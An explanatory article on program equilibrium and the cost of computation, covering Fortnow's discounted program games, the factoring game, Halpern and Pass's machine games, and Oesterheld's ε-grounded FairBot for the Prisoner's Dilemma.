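If the other program halts, player 1's program determines its action and punishes it. A program that goes straight crashes and earns 0, and one that swerves earns at most 1. Player 1's program may take a long time to run the other program, but this delay lowers player 1's payoff and does not help player 2.

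If player 2's program never halts, player 1's program runs it forever and never outputs an action either. Both players then earn 0, so player 2 loses almost 2.5 by switching to such a program. Player 1 loses too, but the equilibrium requires only that player 2 cannot gain by switching. A player who cared only about reducing the opponent's score might still choose a program that never halts, as some of the tournament entrants did.

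Player 2 might also try to save time by submitting a program that makes the right move without checking player 1's text. Player 1's program would treat this as a deviation and punish it. Each player therefore keeps the comparison, even though running it lowers their payoff, because the other program checks for it.

The proof covers more outcomes than the theorem does. The punishing program determines the deviator's actual move before it replies, so the deviator can get at most the highest worst-case payoff among its available actions. This is never higher than the pure minimax payoff and may be much lower. In matching pennies with 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the pure minimax payoff is 1 for both players, so the theorem does not apply. But a program that can simulate its opponent's coin always wins, so the same construction would sustain payoffs of 0.5 each.

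### One added space can cost both players everything

Andrew Critch, who studies programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other, objects that these equilibria are fragile because, like CliqueBot's, they depend on testing whether two programs are equal.

A mismatch can do more damage in Fortnow's construction. Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma submit his program for mutual cooperation, but one copy has an extra space that the text comparison does not ignore. Each program finds a mismatch and simulates the other, so the simulations nest without end, as they do between two simulating FairBots. Both players earn 0, whereas two mismatched CliqueBots would earn 1 each.

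The simulating FairBot has the same problem against Fortnow's program. FairBot would cooperate if it found that its opponent cooperates, but its text is not the agreed one, so Fortnow's program simulates it, and the two simulate each other forever. CooperateBot does halt, but Fortnow's program defects against it because its text is not the agreed one either.

Limiting the simulation would prevent this, but the author would again have to choose a default action. Fortnow needs no limit in the theorem because the agreed programs never simulate each other in equilibrium. The penalty for endless running only has to deter players from submitting other programs.

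### When reading earns nothing

A threat of punishment gives a player a reason to read the other program only if there is something to lose. Fortnow shows this with the following game, in which player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players agree to toss a shared coin to choose between up-left and down-right. Player 1 always earns 1 and player 2 earns 5 or 1, so the average payoffs are 1 and 3. If computation did not reduce payoffs, programs could enforce this agreement. Player 2 would not play left every time, because player 1's program would detect this and play down, leaving player 2 with 1.

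With discounting, the agreement breaks down. Player 1 can never earn more than 1, and playing up earns 1 whether player 2 plays left or right, so player 2 has no way to punish player 1 for playing up. If checking player 2's program takes a million steps, player 1 earns 0.999999 by following the agreement and slightly more by playing up at once.

Player 1 also cannot randomise between up and down without reading. To give player 2 an average of about 3, player 1 would have to play up with positive probability. Player 2 would then prefer left, because left earns 5 instead of 4 if player 1 plays up, and both moves earn 1 if player 1 plays down. So no equilibrium comes close to the payoffs of 1 and 3.

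The players can still settle on up and left, with each program acting immediately. Player 2 then earns almost 5. The agreement would have held player 2 to 3, but only if player 1 accepted a lower payoff to do the checking. Player 1 gained nothing from the checking, so even a reduction of one millionth is too much.

Fortnow's theorem excludes such games. It requires each player to have some outcome that pays more than the pure minimax payoff, a condition game theorists call a non-empty interior of individually rational strategies. The program can then put a little weight on that outcome, so that each player would lose something by not reading the other's program.

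### A game that needs a price on time

Reducing payoffs as computation time grows can also create an equilibrium where none existed. In the largest-integer game, each player names a whole number. The player with the larger number gets 100 and the other gets 0, while a tie gives each 50. This game has no Nash equilibrium, even with randomisation, because either player can respond to the other's strategy by naming a number large enough to win with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Fortnow observes that Tennenholtz's loop-free programs do not produce an equilibrium either.

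In Fortnow's model, both players can submit a program that names 1 if it recognises the other program as its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and adds one to that program's number. When the two programs recognise each other, each player earns almost 50. A player who switches to another program loses by one if that program halts, however large its number, and gets nothing if it never halts.

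This argument relies on the payoff of zero for running forever. The small discount on each finite step hardly matters, since the programs would still be in equilibrium with δ equal to 1 and the same four rules. Without a penalty for running forever, a player could submit a program that simulates its opponent and tries to name a larger number. The opponent would simulate it in turn, and neither program would finish.

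Finite running time matters more in chess. Fortnow supposes that winning pays 100, drawing 50 and losing 1, so that losing is better than playing forever. In the ordinary game the only equilibrium is perfect play, which nobody knows how to compute quickly. With a discount factor of δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a player who spends more than about 4.6 trillion steps earns less than 1 even by winning, and would have done better to resign at once. Assuming no fast method of perfect play exists, Fortnow argues that players would search a few moves ahead, judge the resulting positions, and stop when a deeper search is no longer worth the time. Human players and chess programs do roughly this. He did not prove that this behavior is an equilibrium, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to describe one exactly.

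### Discount rates as a measure of computing power

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) gives each player a separate discount rate. If a player's rate is ε, t steps of computation multiply the payoff by (1 − ε)^t, so each step reduces the payoff less when the rate is lower. A player can have a low rate because they are patient or because their computer is fast. For example, if both players' payoffs halve every second, a player whose computer executes a million steps per second has a rate of roughly 10⁻⁶, and one whose computer executes a trillion has a rate of roughly 10⁻¹².

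Fixed time limits can also represent computing power, but they create an artificial cutoff. Fortnow and Santhanam imagine a player who has 100 seconds to solve a problem, needs 101, and so gets nothing. Computer scientists often let the limit grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. In a later talk, Fortnow said this creates a race condition, because the player with the larger polynomial can simulate the other, who cannot simulate back. Many games also have no input whose length could set the limit. With discounting, each player decides how much computation is worth the reduction in payoff.

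The players in this model submit programs. Each program receives both discount rates and, if the other player moves first, that player's move, but it does not receive the other program's code. Unlike Fortnow's earlier programs, these can toss coins while they run.

Fortnow and Santhanam are interested in what happens as computers improve and both rates approach zero. A pair of programs M and N is a uniform equilibrium if neither player can gain in the limit by switching to any other program. For player 1 this means that, for every alternative program M′,

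lim inf of u₁(M, N) − u₁(M′, N) ≥ 0

as the rates approach zero, where u₁ is the discounted payoff. The condition for player 2 is the same. The programs themselves stay fixed, but they can use the rates they receive to do more work when steps are cheap.

In a finite game, every Nash equilibrium has a corresponding uniform equilibrium with the same payoffs in the limit, because writing down an action takes only a few steps. Uniform equilibria also exist in many games with infinitely many actions, if the actions can be listed and the payoffs are computable and bounded. In the proof, the programs save time by using higher discount rates than their real ones in their calculations. This gives them a smaller game to solve, and they can solve it approximately before the real discount has much effect.

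The bound on payoffs is necessary. If naming the number i gave a payoff of 2ⁱ, a player could always gain by naming a larger number. Adding a digit takes hardly any extra time but makes the number about ten times as large, so the payoff grows much faster than the discount reduces it.

The largest-integer game also has uniform equilibria, but both players get 0 in all of them. Fortnow and Santhanam give an example where each player names 2 raised to the power 1/ε₁² + 1/ε₂², where ε₁ and ε₂ are the players' rates. If both rates are 0.001, this number has about two million binary digits, and writing it down uses up practically the whole prize. A player who names a smaller number loses, and a larger number takes at least as long to write. When the players can read each other's programs, they can agree to name 1 and keep almost 50 each.

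A large enough difference in computing power lets the stronger player win. Suppose player 1's rate is 10⁻⁴ and player 2's is 10⁻⁹. Player 2 can write a number with a million digits and lose only about 0.1 per cent of the prize. Player 1 would need at least as many digits to match it, which would leave it with almost nothing. In the earlier game of Chicken between programs with different time limits, the weaker player won because its action was settled first. Here the players compete by spending time, so the player that loses less per step wins.

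### Alice's number and Bob's problem

Eli Ben-Sasson, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced the factoring game as a puzzle about computational limits. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob tries to find its prime factors. In Fortnow and Santhanam's version, Bob earns 2 and Alice earns 1 if he succeeds, and the payoffs are swapped if he fails.

Standard game theory predicts that Bob always wins, because every number has a factorisation and a perfectly rational player would know it, but most people would bet on Alice. Multiplying large numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the factors of a well-chosen product, and widely used encryption systems depend on that difficulty.

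Fortnow and Santhanam give Bob the faster computer. If Alice's discount rate is ε, Bob's is εᶜ for some constant c greater than 1. With c = 2 and ε = 10⁻⁶, for example, Bob's rate is 10⁻¹², so the fraction of his payoff he loses with each step is a millionth of the fraction Alice loses.

In the equilibrium where Alice wins, she sends a randomly chosen number and Bob gives up at once. The number's length in binary digits is about 1/ε divided by the logarithm of 1/ε, or about 50,000 digits in this example. Writing it at one step per digit reduces Alice's payoff by about 5 per cent, and this reduction approaches zero as ε does. Bob gets 1 by giving up and would get 2, before discounting, by factoring the number, so factoring is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than about 700 billion steps. No known method can factor a well-chosen number of this length anywhere near that fast.

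If factoring is hard on average, Bob cannot improve on this. A program that earned noticeably more than 1 against Alice's numbers, even at very low discount rates, would have to factor a fair share of them quickly, because slow successes are worth almost nothing. Running it several times, and stopping each run after a suitable number of steps, would then be an efficient method of factoring, which contradicts the assumption that factoring is hard on average.

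If factoring is easy, Alice cannot do better by sending a longer number. Writing one with more than 1/ε digits leaves her with at most 2/e, or about 0.74, even if Bob fails to factor it. She could get almost 1 by quickly sending a small number and losing. She therefore sends numbers with at most 1/ε digits. Bob's payoff shrinks much less with each step than hers, so he can factor these numbers before it falls noticeably. For a large enough c, Alice therefore gets 1 and Bob gets 2 in every uniform equilibrium.

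Alice can thus win exactly when factoring is hard on average for some distribution of numbers that she can sample from in time proportional to their length. She has to be able to find numbers that are hard to factor, so it isn't enough for a few rare ones to exist. The two halves of the proof use slightly different definitions of "hard on average", and Fortnow calls the conditions roughly equivalent in his talk.

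Even if factoring is hard, another uniform equilibrium lets Bob win. Bob's program tries every possible factor, however long this takes, and Alice sends the number 2, which Bob factors at once. Alice would gain nothing by sending a long number, because Bob's program would eventually factor it and she would still earn only 1. But the search would use up Bob's payoff, and in practice he would rather give up. In their slides, Fortnow and Santhanam call this equilibrium spurious because Bob's threat to keep searching is not credible. Since Alice moves first, they expect her to choose the equilibrium in which she wins. They left open how to define an equilibrium concept that rules out such threats.

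### What a price on time leaves out

Discounting payoffs by running time does not account for the work of writing the program. Bob could submit a program containing a table of every number Alice might send and its factors. Finding an entry takes about 1/ε steps, which is few enough at his discount rate for him to win even if factoring is hard.

Uniform equilibrium excludes this because the deviating program must stay the same as the discount rates fall, whereas Bob would need ever larger tables. Fortnow and Santhanam also define a strong uniform equilibrium, which must withstand deviations that change with the rates. Under this definition, Bob wins every equilibrium of the factoring game if his rate is far enough below Alice's. But his table grows exponentially with 1/ε. For numbers with 50,000 binary digits, it could need around 2^50,000 entries, far more than any computer could store.

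If program size can grow only polynomially in 1/ε, Alice can win again, unless relatively small circuits can factor a substantial share of numbers. The table stores the results of work done before the program starts, as a list of acceptable texts does for CliqueBot, and the discount on running time doesn't apply to that work.

### Information in plain view

Bob can see Alice's number, which completely determines its factors, but he doesn't learn them because the computation would reduce his payoff by more than knowing them would add. In his talk, Fortnow mentions a financial application by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge, who in 2009 used computational hardness to hide information in the pricing of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets.

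The factoring game does not carry over directly to programs that read each other. A program has to compute its own action, so another program can find that action by running it, which takes perhaps a few times the program's own running time. If player 2's program had to factor a large number before deciding whether to cooperate, the factoring would reduce player 2's payoff too.

Factoring can still hide how a program treats other opponents. Suppose player 2's program contains a large number m and cooperates unless the opponent's text includes two numbers greater than 1 whose product is m. Checking a given text takes only some multiplication, so player 1's program can quickly find out how player 2's program will treat it. But player 1 would have to factor m to find a text that would make player 2's program defect. Player 2 may already know the factors, having made m by multiplying two large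 primes, and can give them to anyone whose program should be treated differently.

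## Machine games: a general model of costly computation

In Fortnow's model, running time is the only computational resource that affects payoffs. Computation also takes memory and random numbers, and somebody has to find or write the program. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) built a model called a Bayesian machine game, in which any of these can affect payoffs. The players choose Turing machines instead of actions, and their payoffs depend both on what the machines do and on how much computation they use.

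### How the game works

"Bayesian" means that players may have private information, which game theorists call a player's type. A type could be the value a bidder places on a painting, or a number that the player has to factor. The game runs as follows:

1. Each player i chooses a machine Mᵢ.
2. Chance draws a type tᵢ for each player, a string of 0s and 1s, from a probability distribution that everyone knows.
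3. Each machine receives its player's type and an endless string of random bits, and outputs an action aᵢ. If it never halts, its output is a special symbol, ω (omega).
4. A complexity function Cᵢ assigns a whole number cᵢ to the machine's run.
5. Player i earns uᵢ(t, a, c), where t, a and c list the types, actions and complexities of all players.

The complexity can stand for steps, memory, program length, or the difficulty of replacing the player's current program. Fortnow's discounting is the special case in which complexity is the number of steps and each step discounts the payoff by the factor δ. Because uᵢ depends on every player's complexity, players may also care how much their rivals compute. One player might want only to run faster than the opponent, while another, like the tournament entrant whose program slept for nine seconds, might want to use up the opponent's time.

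The machines form a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their average payoff over types and random bits by choosing a different machine. An earlier draft, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008), allowed only machines that halt with probability 1. With ω in the model, the payoff function can assign any reward or penalty to running forever, so the modeler can choose how to treat programs that don't halt.

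Each machine runs only on its own type and random bits and does not read the other machines' code, so its action and complexity do not depend on which machine the opponent chose.

### Paying only for what a machine reads

The complexity function takes a machine and its view as inputs. A view is a pair (t; r), where t is the part of the type that the machine reads and r is the string of random bits that it uses. Game theorists usually include the whole type and all the random bits, which makes no difference if computation doesn't affect payoffs. If reading does affect payoffs, the complexity function should assign a lower value to a machine that stops after five symbols than to one that reads five thousand.

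In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent has to guess a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent's type is a long row of signals, each of which matches the bit with the same probability, above one half. A correct guess earns 1, and each signal the agent reads reduces its payoff by a small amount.

Suppose the signals are right 70 per cent of the time and cost 0.02 each. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average. Among machines that read a fixed number of signals and follow the majority, the best reads five and earns about 0.74 after costs. A machine that stops as soon as one answer leads by three signals earns about 0.80. Both machines leave most of a long row unread, whatever it contains. Halpern and Pass suggest that this is why first impressions can outweigh later evidence.

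How much a machine needs to read also depends on which inputs are possible. In another example, two players each receive a long binary number and must say whether the numbers are identical. They know that two different numbers never agree in more than k places, so comparing the first k + 1 digits is enough. For example, when k is 10, they can compare just 11 digits, even if the numbers are a million digits long.

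The players in this example compare digits through a trusted mediator, and they earn nothing if they send more than k + 1 of them. The revelation principle is a standard result that lets the designer of a mechanism assume that players truthfully report all their private information to a mediator. It fails here because a player who reported every digit would earn nothing.

### A number that is not worth testing

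A player receives a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and can answer "prime", answer "composite", or pass. A right answer pays 2, a wrong one −1,000, and passing 1. Running for less than two units of time is free, and running any longer costs 2. Giving a fixed answer takes one unit, but testing any of these numbers takes more than two. About one in 35 of them is prime, which gives these averages:

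| Machine | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Tests the number and answers correctly | 0 |
| Always answers "composite" | about −27 |
| Always answers "prime" | about −971 |
| Always passes | 1 |

The best machine always passes. If computation were free, the only equilibrium of this one-player game would be to test the number, however long it was.

For any particular number, though, passing is not the best reply. If the number is prime, for example, the machine that always answers "prime" earns 2 without computing anything. In an ordinary Bayesian game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for every type that can occur, but that fails here because a machine has to tell primes from composites before it can treat them differently, and doing so costs more than it earns.

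A player could exploit this only by already knowing that the number is prime. To model a player who has seen the number but doesn't know, Halpern and Pass give chance a type, "prime" or "composite", with probabilities that express the player's beliefs. The player is uncertain only because they haven't done the arithmetic that would determine the answer. With the payoffs above, such a player should answer only if more than 99.9 per cent sure. The same method can describe a player who has an opponent's code but has not worked out what it will do.

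If the free running time were longer, a randomised test might fit within it while every deterministic test took too long. Randomising could then be strictly better than using any deterministic machine. This never happens in ordinary games, where every action that a player randomises over in equilibrium has the same expected payoff.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the ordinary game's only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third. In the machine game, a machine that always plays the same action has complexity 1, a machine that randomises has complexity 2, and each player's payoff is reduced by the complexity of their machine.

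Suppose player 1's machine randomises. Some fixed action does at least as well against player 2's machine, because an average cannot exceed the largest payoff in it. Always playing that action also saves the extra 1 that randomising costs, so player 1 gains by switching. The same holds for player 2. If both machines play fixed actions, at least one player is not winning. That player can switch, at no extra cost, to the action that beats the opponent's, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

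Rock-paper-scissors still has no equilibrium if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and only later steps have a cost. A machine that tosses a fair coin T times gets one of 2ᵀ equally likely sequences. Since 2ᵀ is not divisible by 3, no machine with a limit on its running time can choose each action with probability exactly one third. A machine can get exact thirds by tossing two coins, assigning an action to each of three results, and tossing again after two tails. But it may run past any limit, and a fixed action would do at least as well without the cost of the extra steps. If both machines always stop within 10,000 steps, neither can be exactly uniform, so at least one player gains by switching to another machine.

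In this second version the missing equilibrium hardly matters. Both players can stop and play rock if their first 10,000 tosses are all tails. The chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a player gains practically nothing by switching strategy. Where no exact equilibrium exists, Halpern and Pass recommend approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching, as a guide to play. The approximation is poor if randomising costs 1. When both players choose evenly among the three actions, each can gain 1 by switching to a fixed action, the same as the payoff from a win.

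People seem to find randomising hard. Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that professional tennis players switch the side of their serve too often. Halpern and Pass reply that randomness only has to be good enough for the opponent at hand. A server could use a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long sequence. An observer with limited computing power can predict this sequence at most slightly better than by guessing. If running a predictor costs the receiver more than this slight advantage is worth, the receiver does best not to try, and the server has no reason to generate better randomness.

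The generator can be public. Suppose a 128-bit seed determines 1,000 serves. After a few hundred serves, the receiver usually has enough information to determine the seed, and therefore every remaining serve, but finding the seed by trial could take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

### When an equilibrium exists

Halpern and Pass prove that a machine game has a Nash equilibrium under these conditions:

- There are finitely many types.
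- Each player chooses from a finite set of deterministic machines, or holds a lottery over them.
- The lottery is free, so a player pays only for the machine that it selects.
- A program can calculate the game's probabilities and payoffs to any desired accuracy.

The proof treats each deterministic machine as an action in an ordinary finite game, with the cost of computation already included in the payoffs. John Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, possibly with randomisation. For a machine to carry out the randomisation, the equilibrium probabilities must be computable. A theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg ensures that some equilibrium meets this condition, because if the inequalities that define an equilibrium have any solution, they also have one in computable numbers. A machine can then choose which deterministic machine to run by generating a random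 binary fraction digit by digit until the digits determine the choice. This procedure stops with probability 1, but nobody can say in advance when.

In rock-paper-scissors, a free lottery over "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" restores the usual equilibrium. The finiteness condition is also needed, because the largest-integer game has no equilibrium even if randomising is free. Free polynomial-time randomisation is enough for an approximate equilibrium.

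People struggle to act at random, so the assumption that players can choose a machine at random without computational cost may seem unrealistic. Halpern and Pass point to Robert Aumann's interpretation, in which each player uses one deterministic machine and the probabilities describe the other players' beliefs about which machine it is.

### Tit for tat when memory has a price

Halpern and Pass also apply their model to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, N. Their payoffs are larger than those used so far:

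| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

A payoff in round m is multiplied by δᵐ, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. Here δ discounts later rounds, not steps of computation. If computation is free, both players defect in every round in equilibrium, by backward induction from the last round.

Halpern and Pass subtract at least α from the payoff of any machine that uses memory. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action, needs no memory because the machine receives that action as input before each round.

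Against tit for tat, the best plan with free memory is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 in that round. But a machine needs memory to count the rounds and know which is the last. The late defection adds 2δᴺ to the machine's payoff and the extra memory subtracts at least α, so there is no gain if α ≥ 2δᴺ. With δ = 0.9, the defection is worth 1.18 in a game of five rounds, 0.24 in a game of 20 and 0.00005 in a game of 100. Any positive α, however small, therefore removes the gain in a long enough game, though counting may still be worthwhile in a short one.

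Defecting earlier, in round k, gains 2δᵏ but loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹ in the next round, when tit for tat retaliates. This is a net loss for δ above 0.5.

A machine without memory could also defect at random, which might put its first defection in the last round. But from the second round on, its input is always that the opponent cooperated, so it is at least as likely to defect too early as to defect for the first time in the last round. If p is the probability of a first defection in the last round, the expected gain is at most pδᴺ⁻¹(2 − 4δ), which is negative for δ above 0.5. So for more than two rounds, and with α at least 2δᴺ, tit for tat on both sides is an equilibrium.

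Halpern and Pass add that cooperation lasts almost to the end even if using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player uses tit for tat, and the other counts the rounds and defects in the last one.

### Bounding computation or charging for it

Economists had already studied repeated games between finite automata, whose states serve as their memory. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) capped the number of states but did not reduce a player's payoff for using more states within the cap. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, restates that paper's theorem. For every whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ, some equilibrium gives both players within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation.

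The cap on states may be much larger than the number of rounds T, so it does not always stop an automaton from counting them. The equilibrium strategies instead use up the states by making the players take random actions for a while and remember them. Halpern and Pass consider such strategies too complex to explain why people cooperate. The cap also has to stay well below an exponential function of T, because Neyman shows that with automata of exponential size, the game has the same equilibria as the unrestricted game, in which both players always defect.

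Penalizing states can have the opposite effect. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied an infinitely repeated game in which players care first about their average payoff and prefer fewer states only to break ties. This amounts to an infinitesimal penalty for each state in each round. An automaton's action depends on its state, so tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Two tit-for-tat automata always cooperate and never enter the defecting state, so either player can reduce the penalty by dropping that state. But the remaining automaton cooperates unconditionally, and the opponent's best response is to always defect.

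Rubinstein required a solution to be stable at every stage of the game, so that neither player ever wants to switch to a different automaton. He proved that constant mutual cooperation cannot be a solution, because players keep the ability to punish only if it uses states that the automaton needs anyway. Tit for tat fails in his model because the ability to punish requires an extra state. It succeeds in Halpern and Pass's model because that ability adds no computational cost there.

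Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found strong restrictions on equilibria in repeated games more generally. These restrictions, too, depend on details of the model. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved that the full folk theorem holds again if memory is costly and players can randomise over automata.

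### Giving the machines each other's code

A machine game becomes a program game if each machine also receives the text of the opponent's machine. This text cannot be part of the type, because chance draws the types, whereas the opponent chooses the text. Halpern and Pass extend their model to let machines exchange messages, but a machine could send a false text, so the referee has to supply the real one.

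The view then has three parts, (s; t; r), where s contains the symbols of the opponent's text that the machine reads. Player 1's action is M₁(⟨M₂⟩, t₁; r₁), where ⟨M₂⟩ is the text of M₂, and the complexity is C₁(M₁, s₁; t₁; r₁). The definitions of payoffs and equilibrium do not change. Each text is a fixed string, so every pair of machines produces a definite result for given types and random bits. For example, two simulating FairBots both output ω.

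Suppose that in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each symbol a program reads lowers its player's payoff by c. Two CliqueBots with texts of n symbols read each other completely and earn 3 − cn each, while a player who switches to another program earns at most 1. The CliqueBots are therefore an equilibrium as long as cn is at most 2. For a text of 500 symbols, this means c can be up to 0.004.

A program that reads only part of its opponent's code has a short view. Suppose player 1 plays Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, against a program drawn at random from a known population in which half the programs swerve and half go straight. Each program has 1,000 symbols and starts with a 20-symbol label, "careful" or "bold", which is correct for nine in ten programs of either kind. Each symbol read lowers player 1's payoff by 0.001, and reading a whole program reveals what it will do.

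| Player 1's machine reads | Average payoff before costs | Cost | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| The label | 2.40 | 0.02 | 2.38 |
| The whole program | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Player 1's best choice is to read the label and stop, although this leaves a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a program whose code is fully visible.

This works only if nobody chooses the labels strategically. An author who knows that player 1 reads just 20 symbols will write "bold" and go straight, earning 4. Once every author does this, the label carries no information, and player 1 might as well swerve without reading. An opponent can safely depart from what the rest of its code suggests in any part that the reader skips.

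A machine can also read all its input but compute too little, like a player who sees a large number but doesn't test whether it is prime. The view is then complete, so the complexity function has to count computation steps rather than symbols read.

Authors who want others to understand their programs can reduce the computation this takes. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that holds a secret worth $1 million and has a 40-bit combination. Learning the first 20 bits reveals nothing about the secret, so by the usual measure they have no value. But knowing them cuts the number of combinations to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At one cent per attempt, the maximum cost of opening the safe falls from $11 billion to about $10,500. Halpern and Pass call this the value of computational information and develop the idea in a companion paper, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011).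 The factors that player 2 could hand out in the earlier factoring example have the same kind of value.

The existence proof still works if each player draws a deterministic program from a finite set by a free lottery and the opponent receives the text of the program drawn. It fails if the opponent receives the text of the lottery instead, because the opponent's machine may respond to that text in a way that is not an average of its responses to the individual programs.

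### What the players know for free

In Halpern and Pass's model, players incur a cost for running a machine but not for choosing it. Halpern and Pass assume that players know what every available machine costs on every relevant input, and which machine is best.

This is a strong assumption when machines read code. To find the best reply to M₂, player 1 has to know how M₂ responds to every text that player 1 might submit. Player 1 therefore knows the opponent's program before player 1's machine reads any of it. When two CliqueBots are in equilibrium, reading gives the players no new information. It makes each machine's action depend on the opponent's text, which gives the opponent a reason not to change that text. Reading provides information only if a player doesn't know which program their own machine will meet, as in the Chicken example.

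Halpern and Pass reply that the assumption suits experienced players, who have learned through experiment or analysis how the machines behave. For less experienced players, the complexity function can depend on chance, so that they are unsure how long a machine will run. Halpern and Pass concede that this does not go far enough, because the player still needs a probability that a given machine will halt within, for example, 10,000 steps, and working that out takes computation too. The model could count this computation too, but then it is unclear what the best decision is for a player who has not yet worked out the probabilities.

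Finding alternatives also takes effort, as it does for a chess player looking for interesting moves. Halpern and Pass propose that each player start with a few machines it understands. The player can then think, which may produce new machines or better estimates of the old ones, and can stop and act at any time. Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm had already studied bidders who pay to work out what an item is worth to them.

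### Costs that can explain any behaviour

Halpern and Pass point out that the right costs can turn almost any behaviour into an equilibrium. In any ordinary game, any strategies that machines can carry out become best, whatever the other players do, if all other strategies have a high enough cost. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, for example, a cost of 1.5 for any machine that defects outweighs the one point gained by defecting.

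They answer that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because changing takes effort. For example, if a website offers a ready-made program, anyone who wants a different one has to write it, and a small possible gain may not justify the work. They also stress that the framework restricts behaviour only when combined with assumptions about particular costs.

An explanation of this kind is only as good as the evidence for the costs. Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation of tit for tat by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If the players' behaviour changes, remembering the round number probably had a cost. Halpern and Pass do not report running this experiment. Until somebody measures the costs separately, a modeller can choose whether the model predicts tit for tat, since assigning a cost to memory produces that prediction and assigning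 a cost to every state removes it.

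## Simulation that stops at random

A charge for running time deters players from submitting programs that run forever, but it does not help two simulating FairBots reach an action. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved that problem by adding one line to FairBot. The new program, the ε-grounded FairBot, takes two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
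2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program on its own text and copies the resulting action.

The program's author chooses ε (epsilon), which here is a probability of stopping, not a discount rate.

### Why the chain of simulations ends

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program has a 95 per cent chance of running player 2's program, which has a 95 per cent chance of running player 1's program again, and so on. These chances are independent, so the chance that the chain continues beyond n runs is 0.95ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

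The last program in the chain cooperates, because an ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates when it doesn't run a simulation. Each program above it copies the action of the program it simulated, so they all cooperate, including Player 1's real program. Player 2's real program runs a separate chain, usually of a different length, and also cooperates, so both players earn 3.

On average, a chain has 1/ε runs (20 in this example), counting the real program. A chain goes past 100 runs with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

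The two programs need not be identical, so an extra space in one of them does not prevent cooperation. In a later note, Oesterheld states the result for programs with different values of ε, one of which may be zero. An ordinary simulating FairBot can therefore cooperate with an ε-grounded one, although the average chain of simulations is about twice as long because only every second program can end it. The note also shows that ε-grounded FairBots cooperate with FairBots that search for proofs.

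Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. The innermost program corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, in which tit for tat cooperates, and each program above it copies the opponent's action from the round before. Only the last round is actually played, and the earlier ones are simulated. He turns other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, provided they react only to the opponent's previous action.

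### Choosing epsilon

Cooperating without looking benefits defectors. DefectBot earns 4 if the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates at once and 1 if it runs a simulation, so on average DefectBot earns

4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

Mutual cooperation pays 3, so switching to DefectBot does not pay as long as ε is at most 2/3.

A player could also submit a program that acts at random, as the top three entries in the 2013 tournament did. If the opponent defects with probability p, FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)p, and the opponent earns 3 − (2 − 3ε)p on average. When ε is below 2/3, this is less than 3 for any p above zero, so defecting occasionally also earns less than always cooperating.

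The argument assumes that a program gets the same information in a simulation as in the match. If it could tell the two apart, it could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match and earn 4.

The choice of ε affects both the running time and the payoffs against a defector:

| ε | Average runs per chain | Chance of more than 100 runs | DefectBot earns | FairBot earns against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
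| 0.5 | 2 | practically zero | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 5 | practically zero | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.003 | 0.999 |

Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the average chain five times as long and reduces FairBot's loss against DefectBot by 0.04 points. It doesn't change FairBot's score against another FairBot, because the two cooperate at either value.

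In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Filan objected that this back-and-forth is wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, especially for very small ε, and suggested that a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could check whether the opponent is also an ε-grounded FairBot. If so, it could draw the length of the chain at random instead of running the chain. It might also detect that every program in the chain just passes "cooperate" along, and return that action immediately. The compiler would need to recognise a few specific patterns, not prove things about arbitrary programs, so it would save no time against an opponent with an unfamiliar structure.

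### A time limit on the chain

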